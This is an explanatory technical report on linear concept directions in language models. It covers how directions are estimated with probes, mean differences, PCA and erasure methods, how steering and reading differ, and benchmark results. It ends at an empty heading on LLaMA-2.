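# Measuring linear concept directions in large language models and testing toy-model predictions against them

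## Concepts, activations and toy models

A large language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Many familiar concepts, such as gender, the language of a passage or the truth of a statement, correspond approximately to directions in the space of those numbers. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the family of claims that language models encode concepts as directions or low-dimensional subspaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

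Much of that work assumes the hypothesis and builds tools on it to detect concepts inside a model or change the model's output. Why training produces straight directions at all, and why only for some concepts, remains an open problem. Several groups have studied it using toy models, which are learning systems simple enough to solve on paper or inspect completely. Researchers then have to test a toy model's predictions in a pretrained model, meaning a language model that has already learned from a large body of real text.

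### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) stresses that a network could do this by more than one method. It could make some progress by tallying word sequences, and it could also form internal representations of the things the text is about.

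Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. A lookup table first gives each token a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \text{update}_l .$$

The running sum is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer for one position in the text is an *activation*. Part of each update draws on earlier positions, so in "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the vector at the final "a" depends on the whole phrase. Layers update the residual stream by addition, so when a researcher adds a vector to it by hand, as in later experiments, the change has the same form as a layer's own contribution.

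After the last layer the model holds one vector for the text so far, the *context vector* $c(x)$. It also has a learned *output vector* $u(y)$ for every possible next token $y$. (Papers usually call the two embedding and unembedding.) Their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and sums the results, is the token's score. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(c(x)\cdot u(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(c(x)\cdot u(y'))} .$$

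Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator, which leaves

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = c(x)\cdot\big(u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})\big).$$

So the model's preference between two words depends on the words only through the difference between their vectors. Much of the theory starts from this result, including *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024). But the result holds only at the very end of the network. The proofs concern the last layer, while, as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments on sentiment, political leaning and other concepts tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

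### King, queen, man and woman

The idea of a concept direction predates transformers. Older systems learned a single fixed vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that simple arithmetic on such vectors could solve analogies. A second paper by Mikolov and colleagues, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), gives the now-famous example that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" produces a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

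Two invented dimensions are enough to see how this works. Let

- man = (1, −1) and woman = (1, 1),
- king = (4, −1) and queen = (5, 2).

"Man" and "woman" form a *counterfactual pair*, two words that differ in one concept only, and the difference between their vectors is the pair's *offset*, here (0, 2). The offset from king to queen is (1, 3). The two are not identical, but they point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of this is *cosine similarity*,

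$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert},$$

which divides the inner product by both lengths. It equals 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones (its value depends on the coordinates in which one writes the vectors). For the two gender offsets it is 0.95. The cosine between offsets of the same concept, measured in different contexts, is that concept's *parallelism*.

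Adding the offset (0, 2) to king gives (4, 1). The answer to the analogy is queen, which has the highest cosine with that point, at 0.99, compared with 0.88 for king, 0.86 for woman and 0.51 for man. A *concept direction* for gender is a single direction that represents all the gender offsets, such as their average.

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) reran the method with real word vectors on a standard set of analogies. The word nearest to the landing point was the starting word, "king" in this example, in 93% of cases. The method works in practice because the software excludes the three words of the question from the possible answers. With those words excluded, a right answer may only mean that the two words of a pair are close together. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by ignoring the offset and picking the nearest neighbour of the starting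 word. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% right.

The offsets did help. The full method beat these baselines in every category, and in one of his three vector spaces it averaged 60% correct, 36 points above the nearest-neighbour guess. But accuracy also depends heavily on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, another widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% on one analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one. The famous example shows that parallel offsets can occur, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

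### Three claims called "linear"

Researchers who say that a model represents gender linearly may mean any of three things. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) calls them subspace, measurement and intervention.

- Parallel offsets: the differences king→queen, man→woman and so on all point the same way.
- Reading: a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold, can tell whether the concept is present.
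- Steering: adding a multiple of the concept direction to an activation changes the output accordingly.

Steering is the least intuitive of these, but the invented vectors can illustrate it too. Suppose they are the output vectors of a model with a four-word vocabulary, and the text "He is the" has the context vector (0.3, −0.6). Steering then adds (0, 1), a pure gender direction, to that context vector.

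| Next word | Output vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) | 23% | 6% |
| woman | (1, 1) | 7% | 13% |
| king | (4, −1) | 57% | 15% |
| queen | (5, 2) | 13% | 66% |

The odds of *queen* against *king* rise from about 1:4.5 to about 4.5:1, and *woman* becomes more likely than *man*. The combined probability of the two royal words also rises, unintentionally, from 70% to 81%, because with these numbers *queen* differs slightly from *woman* along the gender axis as well.

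One of the three claims can be true while another is false, as very small examples show.

Parallel offsets do not guarantee a working probe. If man, woman, king and queen lie on a single line at 0, 2, 3 and 5, both gender offsets equal 2 and so are parallel, but male and female words alternate along the line and no threshold separates them. Successful steering does not guarantee a working probe either. If these positions are output vectors, adding 1 to the context value raises the odds of the female word over the male word in both pairs, but there is still no threshold that separates male from female words.

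Now suppose that the offset is (1, 5) for one pair and (1, −5) for the other, and that the first coordinate is 0 for every male word and 1 for every female word. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every word correctly, and adding (1, 0) to the context vector favours the female word equally in both pairs. Reading and steering both succeed even though the offsets point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) similarly argues that steering real models requires only places in the network where an added vector has predictable effects, not perfect linearity.

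The remaining gap, between representing a concept and using it, matters most in practice. Even when offsets are parallel and a probe is perfect, later layers may not use the direction, in which case adding to it does nothing. Lee and colleagues call the claims that a representation forms and that the rest of the network uses it "logically distinct", and only an intervention can test the second. But an intervention can succeed without involving any concept. By the log-ratio formula, adding $\alpha(u(a)-u(b))$ to the context vector shifts the log-odds of token $a$ over token $b$ by $\alpha\lVert u(a)-u(b)\rVert^2$, which is positive for *any* two tokens with different output vectors and any positive $\alpha$. One can even steer from "king" to "Thursday" this way. Evidence for a concept therefore has to come from pairs that weren't used to build the direction.

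Some concepts have no counterfactual pairs, so the claim about parallel offsets does not apply to them. "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, has no opposite in the way "king" has "queen". Researchers at Anthropic still found a direction for it in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the researchers held the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge. This is strong evidence that the direction can steer the model.

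The claims are connected. At the last layer, the difference $u(\text{queen}) - u(\text{king})$ gives the weights of a probe for which of the two words comes next, as the log-ratio formula shows. Park and colleagues build on this to unify the three notions under a specially chosen inner product. Their result doesn't cover an ordinary probe in a middle layer, because that probe learns its weights from labelled examples. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, arguing that an offset and a probe are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

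The result also depends on how the concept is defined. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Anyone who had tried only the black-against-white probes would have concluded that the network does not encode the board linearly. Lee and colleagues draw the lesson that a testable claim has to name the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data. Without those details, the hypothesis could mean that all concepts are directions, which already has counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It could also mean only that some concepts are directions, which no counterexample can refute.

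### Why researchers build toy models

A *toy model* is a learning system simplified enough that a researcher can solve it on paper or inspect it completely. It may be a set of equations describing how word vectors change during training or a small network trained on artificial data. Researchers use toy models partly because full language models have up to trillions of parameters and learn from a combinatorially vast space of possible texts. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names this scale as a main obstacle to analysing how they learn.

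Researchers also know which concepts a toy model contains, because they put them there. If a probe for some concept fails in a pretrained model, the concept may be absent, the network may encode it in some other form, or the researcher may have defined it badly, as with the Othello pieces. In their toy model, Jiang and colleagues describe every token by a list of yes-or-no concepts. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines the royalty concept but not the gender concept. Every counterfactual pair is available by construction, so researchers can check its offset without arguing about how to define the concept.

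Researchers can also use a toy model's known ground truth to test their measures. In *superposition*, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a synthetic setting with superposition to find out which aspects of this overlap its measures detect.

Toy models also let a researcher follow the training. If the system is simple enough, the researcher can derive which direction appears, when it appears and which property of the data causes it, then change that property and check whether the direction changes as predicted. With a large pretrained model, the researcher usually has only the final trained model.

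Toy models rely on simplifying assumptions. Jiang and colleagues, for example, assume that each combination of concepts has its own token, so the concepts can always be identified from the word. English has "king" and "queen", but no separate word for most combinations of sentiment, topic, tense and truth. This assumption may be harmless, or the whole result may depend on it. Researchers cannot tell which from the mathematics alone, so they have to test the prediction on a pretrained model.

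### Four levels of transfer

"The theory holds in real models" can mean very different things, so this report sorts such claims on a four-level scale, which does not come from any of the papers. An invented example illustrates all four levels. Suppose a small network learns an artificial language with singular and plural nouns, and its plural offsets are parallel. Suppose also that concepts that appear more often in its training data have higher parallelism, and that a tenfold increase in frequency raises it from 0.3 to 0.6. Finally, suppose the cause is that the network learns what plurals have in common before it learns the individual nouns.

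At the level of the phenomenon, plural offsets in a pretrained model are also parallel, clearly more so than offsets between randomly paired words. This is the least demanding level of agreement and often the least informative, since rival toy models may predict the same thing.

Frequent concepts have higher parallelism than rare ones in the pretrained model, as they do in the toy model. The toy model therefore correctly predicts both that frequency affects parallelism and the direction of the effect.

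A tenfold increase in frequency raises parallelism in the pretrained model from 0.3 to about 0.6. If parallelism had risen only to 0.33, the pretrained model would have matched the toy model in the direction of the effect but not in its size.

In snapshots from the pretrained model's training, the common plural direction forms before the individual nouns separate. The offsets are no longer parallel in a second training run whose data was rearranged to prevent that order.

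These levels are not strictly ordered. A mechanism can carry over to a real model even if the size does not, because the real model has to fit thousands of other concepts into the same dimensions. The size can also match by luck, particularly if the researcher tuned the toy model's settings to the real data beforehand. Mechanism usually takes the most work to test, since observing a finished model is seldom enough and researchers have to follow the training, preferably intervening in it.

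## How a concept direction is estimated from activations

To estimate a direction for sentiment in a model, a researcher collects reviews, labels each one positive or negative, and runs them through the model. She records one activation vector per review, usually at the last token and at one chosen layer. Several methods can reduce these labelled vectors to a single direction, and they can give quite different directions from the same data.

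### Averaging the differences

The most direct method uses counterfactual pairs, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful". If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the two texts of pair $i$, the estimate is the average offset over all $k$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right).$$

One pair of prompts is enough to compute a concept direction. Activation Addition, one of the methods described in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's. But the result contains everything that differs between the two prompts, including spelling and word frequency. Averaging the differences over more pairs cancels whatever varies from pair to pair, but not a difference that all the pairs share. For example, if every prompt with negative sentiment contains the word "not", the direction mixes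 sentiment with negation.

Natural texts rarely come in pairs. *Difference in means* needs only two labelled groups, with average activations $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$:

$$\Delta = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that the two formulas give the same vector when the pairs are complete. Without pairs, the groups can differ in more ways. For example, if most positive reviews are about films and most negative ones are about restaurants, $\Delta$ is partly a topic direction. For a concept with more than two values, such as language, *MAxBench* (2026) computes the difference between every two group means and extracts the leading directions from these differences, which gives a subspace instead of a single line.

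Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis*, derive a variant of averaging from a statistical model. They wanted to remove a restriction in the theory of Park and colleagues, which defines a concept through pairs of single output tokens. Truth is hard to define this way, because no single token in "The earth is flat" makes the sentence false. Such pairs are also ambiguous, because the step from "king" to "queen" is a change of gender, a change of initial letter from k to q, and a step down by one card in a deck.

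Nguyen and Leng therefore use differences $d_i$ between the activations of contrasting prompts of any length. They scale each difference to length 1 and assume that the results scatter around the true direction $m$ according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, m\cdot x}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly the differences cluster. The log-likelihood of all $k$ differences is then $\kappa\, m\cdot\sum_i d_i/\lVert d_i\rVert$ plus a constant, and it is largest when $m$ points along the sum. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore

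$$\hat v \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate differs from the plain average only in giving every pair equal weight, however long its offset. For the two invented gender offsets (0, 2) and (1, 3), the plain average lies 11 degrees from the vertical axis and the maximum-likelihood estimate 9 degrees. Nguyen and Leng found similarly close agreement in LLaMA-2 chat models for truthfulness and utility, especially from the middle layers onwards and with as few as six examples. They also got nearly the same direction when they measured lengths after correcting for the spread of the vocabulary's vectors.

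Plain averaging of prompt differences already extended to concepts that no single token expresses. Their method does too, and its main addition is a statistical justification for the averaging. The ambiguity of king and queen remains, so a researcher still has to choose pairs that vary in everything except the concept.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Averages don't show how widely the activations scatter around them, which can matter a lot. Suppose positive reviews have mean activation (1, 0) and negative reviews have mean activation (−1, 0). Within each group, the activations are Gaussian, with variance 1 in each coordinate and covariance 0.8 between them. The second coordinate could represent emphasis, with emphatic reviews tending to score higher on both coordinates whether or not the reviewer liked the film.

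The difference in means is (2, 0), so the estimated direction is (1, 0). The classifier labels a review positive if its first coordinate is above zero. For positive reviews, that coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the classifier labels about 84% of them correctly.

Many of the errors are positive reviews with little emphasis, whose first coordinate is low for that reason alone. The second coordinate reveals the lack of emphasis, so a classifier can correct for it. The *Fisher discriminant* does this by multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

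$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1. The score $h_1 - 0.8h_2$ still averages 1 for positive and −1 for negative reviews, but its variance is $1 + 0.64 - 1.28 = 0.36$. The means are now 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold instead of 1, and accuracy rises to about 95%.

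The two directions are 39 degrees apart. The second coordinate is useless by itself, since it averages zero in both groups, but it gets a large weight in the discriminant because it cancels noise in the first coordinate.

A *logistic probe* usually reaches a similar direction by search. It models the probability of the positive label as

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

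and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the observed labels are as probable as possible. With plenty of data from the two groups above, $w$ converges to the direction of the discriminant. How far it ends up from the mean difference depends on the concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between the two of 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in a Llama and a Qwen model. For honesty the cosines were 0.94 and 0.80, and the lower value came from the Qwen model, in which the two groups overlapped more.

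Both methods have problems because activations have thousands of dimensions. With 1,000 reviews and 4,096 dimensions, a logistic probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the probe has found the concept, and the direction depends heavily on the penalty that keeps the weights small. The discriminant is computed from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when the matrix is estimated from fewer examples than dimensions.

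The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$w_\lambda \;\propto\; (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta .$$

When $\lambda$ is small, $w_\lambda$ is close to the discriminant direction. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction for scatter weakens and $w_\lambda$ turns continuously towards the mean difference.

### Why the better reader may steer worse

In the worked example, the discriminant classifies reviews better, but it is not necessarily the better vector to add. Adding (2, 0) to every negative review moves the group exactly onto the positive group. Raising the first coordinate by the same amount along the discriminant means adding (2, −1.6), which moves the centre of the negative group to (1, −1.6). Fewer than 3% of real positive reviews lie that far from their centre, relative to the scatter. Later layers were trained on real activations, so it is hard to predict how they will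 process such an unusual one.

In general, multiplying the discriminant $w$ by the covariance $\Sigma$ gives the mean difference $\Delta$, so $\Sigma w = \Delta$. Here $\Sigma(1, -0.8) = (0.36, 0)$. The discriminant is a filter for measuring the concept, while the mean difference describes how activations change when the concept changes.

This still doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better. Suppose later layers respond to sentiment only through some weighted sum $r\cdot h$. Adding a vector of length 1 then has the greatest effect when it points along $r$. If $r$ is (1, 0), the discriminant has 78% of the mean difference's effect. If $r$ points along the discriminant instead, the mean difference has 78% of the discriminant's effect. Researchers can't find $r$ from the labels alone, so they have to intervene in a real model.

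Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions all along the path $w_\lambda$ for two concepts, sentiment and truthfulness. They used three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the change in the odds of positive against negative words. They compared all directions at the same level of side effect, defined as the average change in next-word probabilities on neutral sentences, so that no direction could score higher merely because it disturbed the model more.

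Directions near the discriminant end of the path were best for reading the concept. There, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% at the mean difference. This measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50%. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions were in all six combinations of model and concept. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison across ten layers, the same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

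For sentiment, though, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. Most of this gain came from a mismatch between the texts used for reading and those used for steering. When the researchers matched the texts, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The best reading and steering directions remained separate after matching, so their separation is the more reliable finding.

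### Principal components and consistency

Another common method applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences within pairs. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. For differences $d_i$ with mean $\bar d$, it is the unit vector that maximises

$$\sum_i \big(v\cdot(d_i-\bar d)\big)^2 .$$

If every $d_i$ runs from negative to positive, subtracting $\bar d$ is a problem because it removes the mean difference, the part that all pairs share. Some versions skip the subtraction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* explains that the first component then approaches the mean difference when the groups are far apart compared with the scatter.

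In the worked example they aren't far enough apart. If each pair is one random positive and one random negative review, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant | (0.78, −0.62) | 95% |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 84% |
| PCA without subtracting the mean | (0.94, 0.33) | 78% |
| PCA after subtracting the mean | (0.71, 0.71) | 70% |

PCA tends towards the direction in which the activations vary most, and sentiment and emphasis increase together along that direction. Carefully matched pairs reduce this problem because the two texts share most of their emphasis, which cancels when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's.

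PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, since $v$ and $-v$ fit equally well. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign by majority vote over labelled examples, a step that difference in means doesn't need. The sign ambiguity matters when interpreting Nguyen and Leng's steering results. They shifted the last-layer activations of LLaMA-2-7B in the estimated female direction on 15 prompts where the model ranked "king" first. Steering with their estimate raised the odds of "queen", while steering with PCA's estimate lowered them. The same reversal occurred when they steered from lowercase to uppercase.

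A wrong sign alone would explain both reversals, but not why PCA's French-to-Spanish direction pushed the model towards capital letters, which suggests that PCA had mixed two concepts. On question-answering tests, their method beat PCA by 0.3 to 5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. Since their method's directions nearly match the mean difference, most of that advantage probably comes from averaging rather than from their formula.

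All of these methods need someone to say which text has the concept. Collin Burns and colleagues removed that requirement in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023). For sentiment, one takes an unlabelled review and makes two versions, one ending in the answer "positive" and the other in "negative". Exactly one answer is right. A probe assigns each version a probability of being right, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

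$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. By itself, it would let the probe answer 0.5 for everything, which is useless, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activation of each version so the probe can't simply detect which answer word comes last.

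A probe can reach zero loss without learning anything about sentiment. Suppose half of the reviews are about films and half about books, and the probe outputs 1 when the answer is "positive" for a film or "negative" for a book, and 0 otherwise. Its two outputs for each review always add up to 1 and are always confident, so the loss is zero. Consistency narrows the search to properties that reverse between the two versions, and there can be many such properties. The method also doesn't identify which end of the direction means "right", so in practice researchers still need a few labels.

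### Erasing a concept

A direction can also be used to remove a concept, most simply by subtracting each activation's component along it. This works with the mean difference but can fail with a probe's direction. In the worked example, the two group means still differ after the component along the discriminant is removed, and a new linear probe still reaches 68% accuracy.

In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which solves the problem with a single formula. For a concept with two values it is

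$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\bar h)}{w\cdot\Delta}\,\Delta ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all activations. The formula uses both directions from the worked example. It measures the concept with the discriminant $w$ and subtracts along the mean difference $\Delta$. Afterwards both groups have the same mean, so no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the activation.

LEACE changes the activations least among all linear edits with this guarantee. In the worked example, the average squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for deleting the first coordinate. LEACE needs labels and, like the discriminant, enough data to estimate a covariance matrix. Its guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear classifier can still use any difference in spread between two groups with equal means. The model may also recover the concept in a later layer from earlier, unedited words in the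 text.

### Testing an estimated direction

The easiest way to test an estimated direction is to measure its accuracy on examples that weren't used to estimate it. Related examples must be kept in the same set. If "The film was wonderful" is in the training set and "The film was dreadful" is in the test set, the probe may score higher because it was trained on a nearly identical sentence. But held-out accuracy can't reveal a confound that runs through the whole dataset. If positive reviews are longer in both sets, a direction that tracks length instead of sentiment can still score well.

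The next test therefore changes the context, for example by estimating a sentiment direction from film reviews and testing it on restaurant reviews or reviews in French. A direction that depends on film vocabulary will lose accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map fitted on neutral text to transfer directions from one model to another. Across sentiment and truthfulness, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes at reading the concept. Transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the loss.

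Both tests measure only whether the concept can be read from the activations. Steering can show whether the model uses the direction. Researchers have to judge steering by the model's output, not by the probe's score, because adding the probe's own direction always raises that score. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) plotted the probe's score against the model's probability of expressing the concept. With one of its two steering methods, steered activations typically had a lower concept probability than natural activations with the same score.

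Erasure tests whether a model uses a direction by removing it. If the model uses a gender direction to choose pronouns, removing it should make the choice between "he" and "she" less accurate and leave the rest of the sentence intact. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the direction or may have a second source for the same information.

Researchers can also swap activations between inputs. Take the prompts "My brother said that" and "My sister said that", with activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, and a gender direction $v$ of length 1. The swap gives the first prompt the second one's value along $v$ and leaves everything else alone:

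$$h_A' = h_A + \big(v\cdot h_B - v\cdot h_A\big)\,v .$$

If the direction is right, the model should prefer "she" to "he" as the next word after the swap. Steering requires a researcher to choose how far to move the activation, and a large enough move along almost any direction changes the output in some way. A swap avoids that choice because it uses a value the model itself produced. It also has a natural control, since swapping between two prompts about brothers should leave the pronoun unchanged.

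### AxBench and its successors

For years, each paper tested its own method on its own concepts, which made the results hard to compare. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the main methods on the same 500 concepts in two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the detection test, each method had to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

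The comparison included sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large set of directions without labels) and plain prompting, in which the model receives an instruction to include the concept. The results are averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
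| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 0.65 | 0.11 |

Difference in means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the probe's steering score was less than half that of difference in means. The sparse autoencoders show the same gap between detection and steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best-detecting direction from each autoencoder, the detection score rose to 0.92 but steering didn't improve. Prompting steered far better than all of these methods. The models had been trained to follow instructions, which gave prompting an advantage over adding a vector.

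Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on automatically written descriptions of each direction's meaning. They instead matched directions in Gemma-2-9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering scores for several forums then came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but stayed below those of prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best steering strength for each direction, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all directions. Prompting scores also rose, perhaps because the tags were simpler concepts. AxBench therefore seems to underrate sparse autoencoders, but it is unclear by how much.

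In a larger comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured side effects on general knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. The best methods that edit activations, which learn their intervention by training on the task, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did. However, every activation-editing method that beat prompting on this measure also did more damage overall. Directions computed from averages or PCA generally offered a worse trade-off.

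In the smaller model, difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 points and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.27. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Yang and colleagues then applied the same interventions to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Difference in means still raised the concept score by 0.31, so the direction carried over to the new languages. But the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Judged by the concept score alone, the direction would have seemed to work equally well in every language.

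## Which geometry to use and what to compare against

Much of the evidence for concept directions consists of cosines. But a language model's predictions don't determine the cosine between two of its vectors, and in thousands of dimensions many cosines are close to zero by chance. Interpreting a measured cosine therefore requires justifying the choice of inner product and comparing the cosine with ones computed from meaningless material.

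### Same predictions, different angles

Take any invertible matrix $A$, multiply every output vector by it, and multiply every context vector by its inverse transpose. Every score stays the same:

$$(A^{-\top}c)\cdot(Au) = c^\top A^{-1}A\,u = c\cdot u .$$

The four-word vocabulary from the steering example shows how much this can change. There the text "He is the" had the context vector (0.3, −0.6). Let

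$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-3&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{-\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new context vector is (−1.5, −0.6).

| Word | Old output vector | New output vector | Score, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) | (1, −4) | 0.9 |
| woman | (1, 1) | (1, −2) | −0.3 |
| king | (4, −1) | (4, −13) | 1.8 |
| queen | (5, 2) | (5, −13) | 0.3 |

The offset from man to woman is still (0, 2), but the offset from king to queen has changed from (1, 3) to (1, 0). Parallelism has fallen from 0.95 to 0, although the model gives every word the same probability as before.

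Exactly parallel offsets stay parallel under $A$, because $A$ maps multiples of a vector to multiples of its image. For any two offsets that are not exactly parallel, some $A$ makes them perpendicular. Offsets in real models are only roughly parallel, so a researcher who reports their cosine has to justify the choice of coordinates.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not separable, because the two changes can't be combined.

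Applying the rule directly would require thousands of known concept directions. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If a word picked at random turns out to be French, for example, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a class of inner products and use the simplest member:

$$\langle v,w\rangle_C = v^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\,w ,$$

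where $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This is the same as *whitening* the vectors, which means rescaling the space until they vary equally in every direction, and then taking the ordinary inner product. The rule leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting these numbers.

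The causal inner product doesn't depend on the coordinates. When $A$ multiplies the output vectors, their covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)A^\top$, and the extra matrices cancel. In the example, using the average of each concept's two offsets as its direction gives the following cosines.

| Vectors | Ordinary cosine, old coordinates | Ordinary cosine, new coordinates | Causal cosine, either |
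|---|---|---|---|
| The two gender offsets | 0.95 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Gender and royalty directions | 0.33 | −0.70 | −0.02 |

The causal inner product also connects reading with steering. Let $g$ be the gender direction among output vectors. By the log-ratio formula, $g$ gives the weights for reading gender from a context vector. A good steering vector $s$ has to satisfy $s\cdot g>0$, so that adding it makes female words more likely, and $s\cdot r=0$ for the direction $r$ of every separable concept, so that nothing else changes. The vector

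$$s=\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}g$$

satisfies both conditions, because $s\cdot r=\langle g,r\rangle_C$, which the rule sets to zero. One list of word pairs therefore gives both a probe and a steering vector.

In the earlier steering example, adding (0, 1) to the context vector raised the combined probability of the two royal words from 70% to 81%. The vector $s$, scaled to shift the gender log-odds by the same average amount as (0, 1), is (−0.16, 1.03). Adding $s$ instead raises the probability of "queen" from 13% to 57% and leaves the combined probability of the two royal words at 70%.

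Here the inverse covariance turns a difference between output vectors, which we can already use to read the concept, into a steering vector. It had the opposite role in the film-review example, where it turned a mean difference into a better direction for reading the concept.

### The test in LLaMA-2

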